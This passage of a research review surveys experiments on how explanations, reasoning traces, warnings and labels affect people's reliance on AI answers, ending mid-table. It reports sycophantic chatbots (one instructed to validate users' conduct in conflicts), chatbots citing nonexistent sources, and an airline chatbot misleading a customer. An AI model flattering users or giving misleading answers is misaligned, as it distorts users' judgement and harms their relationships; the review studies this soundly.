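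The material shown with an answer can matter more than whether there is an explanation. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 American adults eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, participants saw one prepared response from a fictitious AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The response came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

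| Shown with Theta's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy when half of Theta's answers are right | Accuracy if 90% were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

The last two columns are calculated from the acceptance rates. The last one assumes that people would accept right and wrong answers at the same rates from a better AI, which may not be true. Participants who saw only Theta's answer did worse than chance because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.

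Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by about five. Sources raised acceptance of right answers by six points and reduced acceptance of wrong ones by ten. Sources alone therefore worked best when Theta was wrong half the time, but at these rates explanations would produce higher accuracy than sources once the AI was right more than about three times in four. A company with a reliable chatbot could find that explanations made its users more accurate on average, even though they accepted more of its errors.

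The links worked like a lower layer, because participants had to open them. They opened links on about a quarter of the occasions when links were available, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. Clicking may not explain the whole gap, since more careful people may have clicked more. The links in this experiment led to real, relevant pages, but Kim and colleagues point out that chatbots sometimes cite pages that do not support their claims or do not exist.

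Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One of Theta's explanations, for example, included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. This suggests that an explanation can help people when it exposes a problem, though participants still accepted most of these answers. The result also depends on only three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways.

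### Brief and extensive reasoning

These experiments tested whether to show an explanation, but designers of a tiered disclosure also have to decide how much detail to give. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, varied how much of the AI's reasoning people saw. They had 752 people act as hiring managers and judge 40 candidates. For the first 20, participants and the AI both had each candidate's ratings for education and experience. For the other 20, participants also had a rating for personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI did not have it. Personality fit counted most in the formula that determined who was a good hire.

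For each candidate, participants made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then decided again, earning 7.5 cents for each correct decision. One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking. Another read one line of reasoning that led to the recommendation, and a third read that line of reasoning plus two others that reached the same conclusion. The text appeared word by word, as it does in commercial chatbots.

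| Reasoning shown | Agreement with the AI, same information | Agreement with the AI, person knew more | Gain in accuracy from the extra information |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

Participants overruled the AI more often when they had information it lacked, but those who saw its reasoning did so less. With the extra information, agreement with the AI was about four points higher among people who saw its reasoning than among those who did not, a statistically significant difference. The difference appeared even though participants knew exactly what information the AI lacked and had to commit to an answer first, a step that sometimes reduces overreliance.

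The smaller gains in accuracy are harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues report that seeing the AI's reasoning made people slightly more accurate in the first half, when following the AI was usually a good idea. This left them less room to improve, so part of the difference in gains may come from a better start rather than a worse finish. The agreement rates show more clearly that people gave the AI too much weight, because the researchers designed the task so that someone with the personality rating could outperform the AI.

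Brief and extensive reasoning had almost the same effect on agreement. A company could therefore shorten a reasoning trace into a summary that still persuades people to accept the answer. But the longer version only added support for the same recommendation, without any doubts or contrary evidence, so the experiment does not test whether people would benefit from detail that could change their minds.

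More detail about the advice itself can also make people more likely to accept wrong advice. Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* were less likely to override wrong advice when the AI split it into parts instead of giving one combined recommendation.

### Traces, summaries and arguments on both sides

Palod and colleagues compared several forms of explanation, including a full trace, a summary, and arguments for and against the answer. Their participants were high school graduates, who knew some science and mathematics but could rarely solve the problems, which came from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. The researchers put 25 people in each of five groups:

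- one group saw only the AI's answer;
- one saw the full trace from the model DeepSeek R1, which had produced the answer;
- one saw a summary of that trace, in fewer than 250 words, by a different model;
- one saw a case for the answer being right, which another model had written afterwards; and
- one saw a case for the answer and a case against it.

The table below shows the results. Its last column gives *d′*, or discrimination, calculated from the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers.

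| Shown | All answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust rate | Judgement accuracy | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.1% | 0.2 |
| Full trace | 64.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.5% | 0.6 |
| Summary | 58.5% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 57.5% | 0.4 |
| Case for the answer | 66.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.0% | 0.4 |
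| Cases for and against | 57.3% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% | 0.5 |

The accuracy figures come from the paper's statistical appendix and are consistent with the acceptance rates. The main text has slightly different values for four of the five groups.

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the full trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, but almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. Their *d′*, which measures the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, was the highest of any group. These figures do not support the paper's conclusion that traces persuaded people to accept both kinds of answer and that only seeing arguments for and against an answer improved their ability to tell the two apart. The answer-only group also had the highest false trust rate, although Palod and colleagues state that traces and one-sided explanations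 significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone.

Most of these differences are too uncertain to rank the formats. The main statistical tests compared showing both sides of the argument with each of the other four formats on accuracy, acceptance of right answers and acceptance of wrong ones. Two of the 12 tests were significant at the usual threshold. People who saw both sides judged answers more accurately than people who saw the answer alone, and accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the case for the answer.

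Even these two results depend on the method of analysis. In a simpler comparison in the same appendix, seeing both sides raised accuracy by 7.3 points, with a plausible range from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 17. The range for the other result also includes zero. Showing arguments for and against is promising enough to test in a larger trial, but this trial was too small to establish that it improves discrimination.

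The trial shows more clearly that people's ratings of explanations can be misleading. Participants were asked whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes 83% of the time for the one-sided case, 72% for the two-sided one, 64% for the summary and 57% for the trace. Yet the one-sided case came from a model that had not produced the answer and had been told to argue that the answer was correct.

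Participants also accepted more answers when they found the trace helpful (87%) than when they did not (36%), but their judgements were less accurate (56% compared with 67%). Traces they found unhelpful may have been a useful warning, since most of the answers that came with them were wrong. If a developer made every trace read smoothly, users could lose that warning without the model making fewer mistakes.

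### Flaws that readers miss

Readers can only benefit from a trace in this way if they notice what is wrong with it. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice such errors. They showed 800 people one moral situation each, described in a picture and a short text, along with an AI's verdict and its reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers removed a critical step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. Participants had to say whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

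| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Average trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Participants who missed an error gave the system an average trust rating of 3.12, close to the rating for sound reasoning, while those who noticed one gave it 1.99. When the reasoning used cautious words like "might", 50% of participants reported an error, compared with 41% when it used confident words like "definitely". Trust ratings hardly differed between the two tones.

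Missing steps are a particular concern for reasoning summaries, which leave out steps by design. If a summary omits the step that went wrong, readers may see only a tidy argument. Park and colleagues also examined reasoning from six AI models and found omissions more often than contradictions or invented details. AI checkers had a similar weakness. When told to look specifically for omissions, one checker caught 90% of them but also wrongly flagged half of the sound reasoning.

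The experiment measured whether people noticed flawed reasoning, which is different from noticing a wrong answer. Moral questions often have no agreed answer. Some participants may have thought a missing step was too obvious to state. Asking participants directly about errors probably also made them more watchful than ordinary users.

A reader could check every step of a trace and still not learn how the model reached its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes an explanation's plausibility (whether people find it coherent) from its faithfulness (whether it reflects what the model did). A plausible explanation that is not faithful can hide the cause of a mistake. In interviews by Kim and colleagues, many participants thought ChatGPT's explanations were at least partly accurate about how it had found the answer, though three people who knew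 a lot about language models firmly rejected this. An unfaithful explanation may still contain a calculation or quotation that the reader can verify, but it is poor evidence that the model will behave the same way next time.

### Detail on request and transparency in levels

Few of these experiments let people decide how much to read. *Progressive Disclosure* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018) came closer to a layered design. It tested a program called the E-meter, which estimated how positive or negative a piece of writing was. One version showed only a gauge with an overall rating. The other also coloured each word according to its effect on the rating.

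Before using either version, participants expected the one with coloured words to be more accurate than the plain gauge. After trying both, the 74 participants split evenly over which they preferred, and average trust did not differ. Some who preferred the gauge found the colours distracting. About a quarter of them thought the gauge considered the context of the whole text, but both versions scored the text word by word in the same way. People shown less detail could therefore imagine the system was more capable than it was.

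The detailed version exposed real errors, such as the system treating "isolated" as unimportant in one participant's account of a bad experience. It also made people doubt the system when its rating had a good basis. Several could not see why "I" counted as slightly negative, although earlier research had linked frequent use of the word to low mood.

In a second study, Springer and Whittaker interviewed 12 students, half of whom saw the coloured words only if they clicked a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?". From these interviews and the first study, they recommended starting with simple feedback and offering more on request, partly because simple feedback can hide errors while people form a rough idea of how a system works. Hiding errors might make the system more pleasant to use, but it could also lead people to trust it too much, especially as the E-meter's ratings were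 off by an average of 16 points on a 100-point scale. The studies offer design ideas, but they are not evidence that progressive disclosure improves calibration, because they did not measure whether people relied on the right ratings and ignored the wrong ones.

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have often found more benefit from adding detail. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) had people plan missions for a group of uncrewed vehicles with the help of a software agent. The lowest level of transparency covered the basics of the agent's plans, the middle level added its reasoning, and the highest also added its predictions and how uncertain they were. The agent's first choice was wrong in three of the eight missions because it lacked outside information, such as what the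 commander intended. Performance and trust improved as transparency increased, and people did not take longer or report a heavier workload.

This seems to conflict with the hiring experiment, in which people also knew something that the AI did not. The results may differ because the highest level for the drone operators included uncertainty, whereas the extensive reasoning about job candidates only repeated the case for the recommendation. The operators were also choosing between two plans, so they could use the details to compare them. Neither experiment tested these explanations, and there may be other reasons, such as the training people received.

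### When more detail helps

Cohen and colleagues found a much larger benefit from explanations when they replaced the visual puzzles with logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Eighty students each answered ten questions, six of which the AI got right.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected | Students' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
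| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students who saw the language model's explanations followed more of the AI's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, so they did not simply become more willing to agree with it. They were also the only group more accurate than the AI. Each group had only 20 students, but this group's advantage in accuracy was large and statistically significant against every other format. They still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

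The logic questions and their explanations were both in words, so students could check each claim against the text of the question. With the visual puzzles, students had to turn a verbal explanation into shapes and patterns before they could check it. This is a plausible reason for the different results, but the experiments also used different AI models and explanations, and Cohen and colleagues caution that they cannot isolate the cause.

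People with relevant knowledge can also make good use of specific evidence. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with AI partners. On part of each quiz, a team agreed on an answer and then saw suggestions from two AI systems, with confidence scores and explanations, before giving its final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, compared with 59.4% for a randomly chosen AI partner. Their final answers were right 81.7% of the time, slightly better than if the teams had always picked the better of their two AI partners.

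When an explanation cited specific clues from the question, teams were 12% more likely to make an appropriate switch away from a wrong answer. In one case, one AI agreed with the team's answer with 95% confidence, while another suggested a different answer with 80% confidence. The team chose the second AI's answer because its explanation cited the text of the question, and that answer was right. Confidence scores were generally a poor guide. When teams and their AI partners disagreed, picking the answer with the highest confidence score worked little better than chance.

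Gor and colleagues did not assign explanations at random, so they cannot show that the clues caused people to switch. An AI that understood a question well might have been more likely both to cite its clues and to answer it correctly. Players gave an explanation as the reason for only 4.4% of their decisions to revise an answer, far less often than they mentioned agreement between the AIs or their own knowledge. They also tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or repeated words from the question, although coherent reasoning was a more reliable sign of a right answer. A chatbot could easily produce quotations without understanding the question.

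These results suggest that more detail helps when readers can check it against something other than the AI's own word and know enough to do so. The logic students had the text of the question, the trivia players had the clues and their own knowledge, and Theta's users had links to accurate pages. The people hiring candidates could follow the AI's reasoning about education and experience, but that reasoning left out a rating, and nothing in it helped them judge how much weight to give that rating.

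The second condition is less certain than the first. In the trial with exam problems, participants said beforehand whether they could solve each one. When they said they could not, their judgement accuracy was still 58.9% with the full trace and 57.0% with the summary, compared with 46.7% with the answer alone. They may have noticed hesitations or obvious mistakes without being able to do the mathematics. When they thought they might solve the problem with more time, their accuracy was 61.7% with the full trace but only 51.8% with the summary. The groups were small, so these results do not establish who needs the full trace and who would do better with a summary.

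For everyday questions, the most useful detail may be much shorter than a trace. The seller who asked a chatbot about marketplace fees would learn little from several paragraphs on how the chatbot interpreted the question. A link to the marketplace's current price list, next to the stated commission, would let the seller check the figure in a few seconds. But the evidence from Theta's users suggests most people would not open the link, so the chatbot should quote the relevant line from the price list in its answer and say when it could not open the page.

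## Experiments on warnings, labels and statements of limits

Most chatbots show the same short warning whatever the question. It could help people by prompting them to look for errors, or it could just make them suspicious of everything. Experiments on warnings, introductions and labels provide direct evidence about the first layer of an AI disclosure, but hardly any gave people a lower layer to open.

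### Warnings about a flattering chatbot

AI systems often flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong, a tendency known as sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) found that sycophancy can make people less willing to repair a relationship after a conflict. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng et al., 2026) then tested whether a warning would protect people.

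They recruited people who had been in a dispute, for example after excluding someone or interfering in another person's business. Each of the 2,610 participants discussed a real conflict with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers had instructed the chatbot, a version of GPT-4o, to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". A control group had no banner above the chat. The other three groups each had one of these banners throughout the conversation:

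- "This chatbot is AI, not human.";
- a warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong"; or
- the same warning, plus a statement that this has harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The table shows how each banner changed the average rating compared with no banner, measured in standard deviations (*d*).

| Rating | "AI, not human" | Flattery warning | Flattery warning and harms |
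|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | No clear change | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | No clear change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Its objectivity | No clear change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | No clear change | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief in being in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Intention to make amends | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

Both fuller warnings significantly lowered all four ratings of the chatbot, but the changes were small. With a *d* of −0.18, the average person who saw the warning would rank at about the 43rd percentile for trust among people who saw no banner, instead of the 50th; with a *d* of −0.11, they would rank at about the 46th. None of the banners significantly changed how strongly people felt they were in the right, or whether they intended to make amends, for example by apologising.

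This does not quite establish that the warnings had no effect on those judgements. Before collecting the data, Ibrahim and colleagues chose 0.15 as the smallest effect that would matter and decided to count a banner as ineffective only if its plausible range excluded a benefit that large. On making amends, the plain AI notice and the warning about harms met this condition, but the range for the simple flattery warning reached 0.17. On feeling in the right, neither of the fuller warnings met it, with possible benefits of up to 0.19 and 0.20. These two warnings' estimated effects on that belief were also nearly as large as their effects on trust in the chatbot's performance. The contrast between changed opinions and unchanged judgements is therefore less sharp than the paper's title suggests, although even the largest plausible benefit is small.

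Everyone in the experiment talked to the flattering chatbot, so the results cannot show what share of its influence the warnings removed. The researchers also could not know who was at fault in each conflict. Some participants may have had good reason to feel in the right, so the experiment tested how much the chatbot influenced people rather than whether they relied on it appropriately.

The "AI, not human" banner resembles the notices that some laws require. These participants probably already knew they were dealing with an AI, so the banner's failure here is weak evidence about how it would affect people who mistake a chatbot for a person.

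Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several reasons why the fuller warnings had so little effect. Sycophancy may work by making people feel understood and cared for, and the warnings did not change those feelings. People may also accept that flattery sways others but doubt that it sways them. Or a warning may give them a false sense that they understand the system, which could make them rely on it more.

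People have to recognise flattery before they can discount it. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices solved problems with a highly sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one. The vast majority could not describe a difference, and they rated both as similarly helpful and reliable. One participant who noticed that the highly sycophantic chatbot had "just validated my ideas" wondered whether the wording of the prompts had caused this.

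*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a perfectly logical user who knows that a chatbot may be sycophantic, but not how often. In simulations, these users spiralled into false beliefs much less often than users who did not know about the sycophancy. But when the chatbot was sycophantic between 10% and 50% of the time, they still did so more often than users of a chatbot that was never sycophantic. Moderate sycophancy was more dangerous to them than extreme sycophancy, which they quickly detected and became sceptical of. The model assumes that users take the warning into account when interpreting every reply, which real people who glance at a banner may not do.

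### An introduction to a skin-lesion checker

Developers can also explain a system's limits before anyone uses it. Ventura and colleagues, whose skin-lesion study measured trust against the AI's real performance, gave 418 UK adults one of five introductions to an AI that looks for melanoma:

1. a basic introduction, without examples of predictions;
2. the introduction with two examples in which the AI was confident;
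3. the introduction with two examples in which it was unconfident;
4. the introduction with one example of each kind; or
5. the introduction with one example of each kind, plus a demonstration that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photo can greatly change the AI's result, even though the lesion is the same.

Participants then judged 15 cases. For each one they saw the AI's melanoma score, a score for how reliable that prediction was likely to be, and a map of the areas that had influenced it. They used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy.

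Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the distance between these ratings and six benchmarks of the AI's performance. The examples made almost no difference, whether they showed the AI at its most or least confident. Compared with the basic introduction, the statement of limits significantly changed the calibration of case-by-case trust on three of the six benchmarks, and of estimated accuracy on four. It had no reliable effect on trust in the system as a whole, measured by a 30-item questionnaire, after the researchers controlled for differences such as people's general tendency to trust AI. This is some evidence that a concrete demonstration of failure can affect judgements when examples alone do not, but the result depends on the benchmark.

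The cases that people saw seemed to matter much more than the introduction. Ventura and colleagues divided the cases into five sets and assigned each participant one set. On average, the set explained about 31% of the variation in how well people's case-by-case trust was calibrated, while the introduction explained about 3%. The researchers conclude that experience with the system was the most influential factor.

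Some of that gap may come from how calibration is calculated. If everyone rated their trust at 70% whatever they saw, people whose set contained 70% correct predictions would look perfectly calibrated, and people whose set contained 50% would be off by 20 percentage points. The set of cases would then explain all the variation in calibration, even though nobody had learned anything from it. In the raw trust ratings, the set explained 6.4% of the variation and the introduction explained another 5.4%, so the two were about equally important. Participants also never learned the true diagnoses, so they had little chance to discover when the AI was wrong.

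Experience seems to have a clearer effect when people can see the errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people use an AI that drew diagrams, with its error rate set at 10%, 30% or 50%. People who saw more errors used it less, so their overall use responded to the AI's reliability without any written statement about it. Errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones, even though failure at an easy task might seem more alarming.

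The skin-lesion study also raises a doubt about trust ratings. Trust had a correlation of .87 with estimated accuracy and .93 with perceived trustworthiness. When researchers ask people how much they trust a particular output, the answer may be little more than a guess at whether the output is right.

### "Can make mistakes"

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews evidence relevant to the chatbots that companies, hospitals and other organisations offer to the public. It separates three steps a warning is supposed to set off: the user becomes sceptical, checks the answer, and changes how far they rely on it. Nearly all of the 18 studies in the review's table measured reliance, but only two examined scepticism. So when a warning fails, it is often unclear whether people ignored it or believed it but failed to find the error.

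Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt but have the weakest and most mixed effects. Only three studies in the table tested such a warning, and the original papers differ more than this summary suggests.

Two experiments used ChatGPT's own notice, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026), 186 medical students diagnosed three imaginary patients and then read advice, supposedly from ChatGPT, that argued for a different diagnosis. They changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% without it. The students so rarely followed the advice that a warning could hardly have reduced the rate further. The data are also compatible with the warning halving the odds of a change or more than doubling them. Because the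 researchers made every case ambiguous between two diagnoses, the trial could not show whether the notice helped students tell good advice from bad.

Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, tested a notice on readers of a one-sided article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. ChatGPT had written most of the article. The notice, shown after the article, changed neither readers' trust in AI-generated information nor their agreement with the article's claims. A longer passage before the article, which explained that AI can repeat human biases and invent facts, lowered trust but had little effect on agreement with the claims.

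In a second experiment, some readers instead got a 77-word correction after an article full of invented evidence. It said fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading and listed the main criticisms of the theory. The correction significantly reduced the article's influence (*d* = 0.36) without significantly changing trust in AI. A longer passage about AI's faults again lowered trust, but its effect on the article's influence was smaller and uncertain (*d* = 0.25). Readers who got both were not detectably more persuaded than people who had never seen the misleading arguments.

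The difference between the effects of the correction and the general warning was well within chance, so the results do not show that a correction works better. A developer would also need to know already which answer was wrong to write such a correction.

A plain notice had a better result in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024). About 400 people answered two difficult LSAT logic questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw GPT-4o's advice, much of which the researchers had altered to be wrong, and answered again. For one group, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it because the chatbot might not know the full context. Another group saw uncertain words highlighted. A third got an argument that supported an answer without stating it.

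The table shows the results for the logic questions when people had first disagreed with the AI. Discrimination, *d′*, is calculated from the other two columns.

| Added to the advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 56% | 0.3 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 0.7 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.4 |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 37% | 0.5 |

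The highlighting and the unstated answer mostly made people follow less advice, whether it was right or wrong. With the reminder, people followed wrong advice less often and right advice at least as often as before, which is what a first layer should achieve. The rate at which people followed right advice, divided by the rate for wrong advice, rose from 1.17 to 1.62.

That improvement needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it, because it was the only significant result among the 12 comparisons of this ratio that Bo and colleagues report, and it came from only two questions. The groups' final answers did not differ significantly in accuracy. The reminder did not significantly improve the ratio for the jars of beans, possibly because people could reread a logic question to check the AI's argument but could not count beans hidden inside a jar.

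An experiment outside the table also had an encouraging result. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), 419 people rated the accuracy of 18 chatbot answers. A third of the answers were true, a third contained subtle inventions and a third contained obvious ones. Half the participants saw each answer beside a warning that it might contain inaccurate information. They rated the false answers as less accurate than the other participants did, but their ratings of the true answers did not differ significantly.

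The effect was small. The difference in how the warning affected ratings of true and false answers accounted for about 1% of the remaining variation in ratings. The conditions also favoured the warning. Participants had to judge accuracy, which people trying to get something done may not stop to do. Some of the errors were obvious, such as replacing "white" with "a brilliant shade of neon green". The researchers had produced them with GPT-3.5, and a current model's mistakes would probably be harder to spot. The experiment also measured only how participants rated the answers, not whether they relied on them.

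The position of a disclaimer may matter too, but there is little evidence on this. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, collected 378 ratings from 52 people, who read short passages about finance, medicine or AI systems. The passages had either no disclaimer or one in small text at the end, in bold at the end, or in a banner at the top. Its position had no significant effect on how much people felt it had influenced them. But when there was no disclaimer, people still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.23 to 3.40 when there was one, so these ratings are weak evidence of what disclaimers do. Todkar also argues that a disclaimer can increase trust by making an AI seem honest about its limits. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is a few written comments.

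### Labels about evidence and authorship

Some labels describe where a text came from or what supports it, instead of warning about errors in general. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two such labels in *Beyond "Made with AI"*. Their 81 participants each read three short academic summaries, about silk, matcha and quantum computing. Some summaries were accurate, while others contained fluently written fabrications, such as a fictional Chinese dynasty. One summary had no label, one had a "Made with AI" banner, and one appeared beside a panel showing how many of its claims had been verified, for example five out of five. Participants rated each summary from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual).

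| Label | False summaries | True summaries | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 |
| "Made with AI" | 5.04 | 6.70 | +1.66 |
| Panel of verified claims | 3.93 | 8.08 | +4.15 |

People clearly separated true summaries from false ones when they saw the panel, but showed no detectable ability to do so without a label. This is by far the largest effect in any of these experiments on labels and warnings, though the researchers had set up the panel so that it was always right. The experiment shows that people will use a clear signal about the text in front of them, but it did not test what happens when the signal is wrong.

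Zhang and colleagues tested that signal separately by building a real checker, which searched for evidence for each claim and measured whether the AI gave consistent answers. They tried it on 200 AI answers, 41 of them wrong. Given one right and one wrong answer, it would score the right one higher about 54% of the time, when chance would give 50%. It struggled partly because a search can find many pages that support popular misconceptions. The checks also took 17 to 26 seconds on average, too slow for an ordinary chat. If people trusted this checker as much as they trusted the perfect panel, they would accept many wrong answers with more confidence.

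The sizes of the gaps are also uncertain, because no topic appeared in both a true and a false version under the same label. With the "Made with AI" banner, for example, the false summary was about quantum computing and the true ones were about silk and matcha. This difference in topic may help explain why the banner seemed to help people separate true from false, even though it contained no information about accuracy. The banner may also have made people read more carefully, but the two explanations can't be separated with this design.

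News organisations can disclose their use of AI in a short label or a detailed one. In *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) tracked people's eyes as they read news articles that AI had edited or largely written. One group saw a single line about the use of AI. The other saw a paragraph that explained what the AI had done, stated that a human had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors.

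Readers with the one-line label spent about 19% longer looking at the page than readers with the detailed label, and their eyes moved around it more. The difference was clearest for articles that AI had only edited. Prajod and colleagues suggest that the one-line label made readers curious about what the AI had done but gave no details, so they searched the article for signs of it. People did not report more mental effort with either label.

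Participants may have looked longer because they were scrutinising the material usefully or because they were distracted. The study did not test which, since it measured neither trust nor reliance. Only 30 people provided usable eye-tracking data, and they came from a research campus and knew a lot about AI. The groups were so small that a few slow readers could also have produced part of the difference.

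The interviews are more relevant to tiered disclosure. Most participants preferred the detailed label, but six thought people would skip it, as they do cookie notices. Fifteen suggested a short label that readers could expand. Nobody tested how many readers would expand it, and many might not. Six of the original 40 participants failed to notice or read the label in at least one session, even though the researchers had asked everyone to read it. The researchers excluded these six from the analysis, so the results describe only people who noticed and read the label.

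### What makes a statement change reliance

Like detailed explanations, general warnings seem to help most when people have something to check an answer against. Readers of the logic questions had that evidence on the page, and some of the false answers in the rating experiment were obviously absurd. Most readers of the economics article probably did not know enough to find its flaws. People who talked to a flattering chatbot about a quarrel had only their own side of the story. No experiment has tested this directly by giving the same warning to people who can check the answers and people who cannot.

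The flattery warning described exactly what the chatbot would do wrong, but this was not enough, because users still had to decide whether a particular sympathetic reply was flattery or a fair judgement. Statements might be more useful if they identified where errors are common. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which telling people where an AI tended to fail improved error detection and appropriate reliance in three fields. Blanchard and colleagues consider this approach promising but note that the evidence is limited. None of the studies they reviewed compared riskier and safer subjects within one experiment, so it remains unclear whether people become more careful when a subject is known to be error-prone.

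Timing is harder to assess, because these experiments varied it together with the wording and the task. The notices with the best results appeared beside each answer, when people could still act on them. But the medical students saw their notice with the advice too, and it made no difference. Frequent notices may also lose their effect. Bo and colleagues, whose participants saw a fixed disclaimer only four times, expect people to become desensitised to it and suggest showing one only when errors are particularly likely.

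Accurate information may not help users at all if it is separate from the AI's answer. Blanchard and colleagues discuss *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case in which the airline's chatbot misled a customer although the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. The tribunal held Air Canada responsible for the chatbot's answer.

A statement of limits could help users find more errors if it named the kind of answer most likely to be wrong. Suppose, as an invented example, that a chatbot gives 100 answers and ten are wrong. Eight of the errors are among its 20 answers about current prices. A user who reads that the chatbot makes mistakes, and checks 20 answers at random, will find two errors on average. A user who reads that its prices are often out of date, and checks the 20 answers about prices, will find eight.

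## Studies of disclosures written for different audiences

A description of where an AI system fails helps only readers who understand it, and a patient may not understand one written for engineers. A developer could write a separate version for each group or one clear version for everyone. Separate versions take more work, and several studies offer evidence on whether they help readers enough to justify it.

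### When separate versions pay

Tailoring disclosures is worthwhile only if different versions work best for different groups. Some invented comprehension scores, out of 100, illustrate this.

| | Engineers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1: full report | 80 | 40 |
| Case 1: plain summary | 85 | 65 |
| Case 2: full report | 80 | 40 |
| Case 2: plain summary | 70 | 65 |

In both cases the summary affects the two groups differently, which statisticians call an interaction. In case 1 the public gains 25 points from the summary and engineers gain five, so everyone should get the summary. Only in case 2 does the ranking reverse. The benefit is:

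Gain from tailoring = average score if each group gets its own best version − average score if everyone gets the single best version

If the groups are the same size, the gain is 75 − 75 = 0 points in case 1 and 72.5 − 67.5 = 5 points in case 2. If engineers are 1% of readers, the gain in case 2 falls to 0.1 points, although an engineer's misunderstanding may affect far more people than a user's.

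Researchers have to give every version to every group to find such a reversal. Showing that novices benefit more than experts from a plain text is not enough.

### One card for three groups

Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *Impact Assessment Card*, came close to this design. They worked with 12 people, including AI developers, compliance experts and members of the public, to create a one-page card that sets out an AI system's benefits, risks, safeguards, data and accuracy. They then compared the card with a full-length impact assessment report on the same topics.

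Each of the 235 participants in the comparison used the card for one imaginary supermarket system and the report for another. One system recognised customers' faces at the checkout, and the other read number plates in the car park. Participants had to write an email of 50 to 250 words for or against the system. Developers and compliance experts wrote to an ethics committee, while members of the public wrote to the organisation using the system.

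| Report / card | Developers (65) | Compliance experts (65) | Public (105) |
|---|---|---|---|
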